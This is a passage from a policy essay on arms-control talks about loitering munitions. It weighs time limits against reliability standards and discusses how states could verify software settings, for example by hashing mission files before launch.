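States have agreed on numerical limits before, including one hour for drifting sea mines in 1907 and fewer than ten submunitions per container in 2008. Ukraine mentioned the 1907 Hague agreements when it defended the list of measures in September.

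The best argument against a single time limit is that duration is a poor measure of danger. A gun that defends a warship against missiles may run for a month in mid-ocean without endangering a civilian, while a munition over a crowded market may endanger civilians within five minutes. A one-hour cap would prohibit the gun's month of operation but allow the munition's five minutes. China and the United Arab Emirates both argued that the right limits depend on the situation, and their argument holds against a single cap on duration.

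Commanders might also treat a numerical limit as permission. If the maximum were two hours, a commander might assume two hours was safe and stop asking whether 20 minutes would do. A limit that every military power accepts may well be one their weapons already meet. States that expect to need long-lasting weapons are unlikely to agree to a tighter one, as the dispute over the active life of anti-vehicle mines showed.

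Some of these objections no longer apply if the figure refers to reliability instead of duration. The commander would choose a time limit for each mission, and the rule would cap how often a munition could remain able to attack after that limit, for example at once in 1,000. The right duration depends on the place and the target, but no commander has a good reason to want a munition that can still attack after their time limit. The warship's gun and the munition over the market could both meet the same standard.

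Such a rule would leave the commander free to choose nine hours. To restrict that choice, states would need separate maximums for different situations, such as a short one for populated areas and a longer one for the open sea. They would then have to agree on what counts as a populated area. The mines protocol avoids this difficulty because a mine stays where it lands, so an army can fence it off.

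Proving the reliability figure would also be expensive. If each of the roughly 3,000 tests used up a $50,000 munition, the tests would cost $150 million. Engineers could test the timer and fuze on the ground for much less, but the M85 bomblet showed that such tests may be a poor predictor of reliability in combat.

### Who would check?

The December text leaves checking to the state that owns the weapon. Each state should review the legality of its weapons, test them in realistic conditions and train the people who use them. It must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. In September, the chair shortened the paragraph on investigations to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs, although Peru had been willing to drop the word "internal", according to the United Nations transcript of that discussion.

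States may also share their methods of legal review, but only voluntarily. The United Kingdom saw this exchange as the best way to build international confidence in the reviews. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. This is a normal position for a drone exporter, but it rules out the most direct way to check a limit that exists only in software.

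An internal investigation may be honest and still fail to convince the other side, as India found after its missile landed in Pakistan.

Numerical limits alone don't make compliance verifiable. The 1996 mines protocol sets precise percentages but has no inspectors, and its parties report on their own compliance. Its advantage is that mines leave evidence. A clearance team that knows how many mines an army used can count what remains and compare it with the limit.

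Outsiders could check some limits on loitering munitions in a similar way:

- **Duration.** Radar may show how long the munition was in the air, but neither radar nor wreckage reveals a software timer.
- **Area.** A radar track shows where the munition went, but not where its operators had allowed it to go.
- **Number of engagements.** Observers can count munitions and impacts. For a reusable drone, they can count the missiles it is able to carry.
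- **Types of targets.** The objects that a munition hit are some evidence of its target profile, but one wrong strike could be an error, a decoy or a deliberate choice.
- **Deactivation.** A state can demonstrate an off-switch to visitors. The demonstration proves that the switch exists, not how often it fails or whether it works under jamming.

The software settings are the hardest part to verify. A state could commit to them in advance without revealing them. Before launch, it would run the mission file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and give the string to a neutral party. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, and changing a single setting produces a different string. After a disputed strike, the state could release the file, and anyone could check that it matched the string.

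This would prevent a government from inventing a stricter time limit after the event, but it would not prove that the munition had been running that file. A government that had set no limit could also refuse to release the file. An army would have to submit a string before every mission, including missions it would prefer not to acknowledge.
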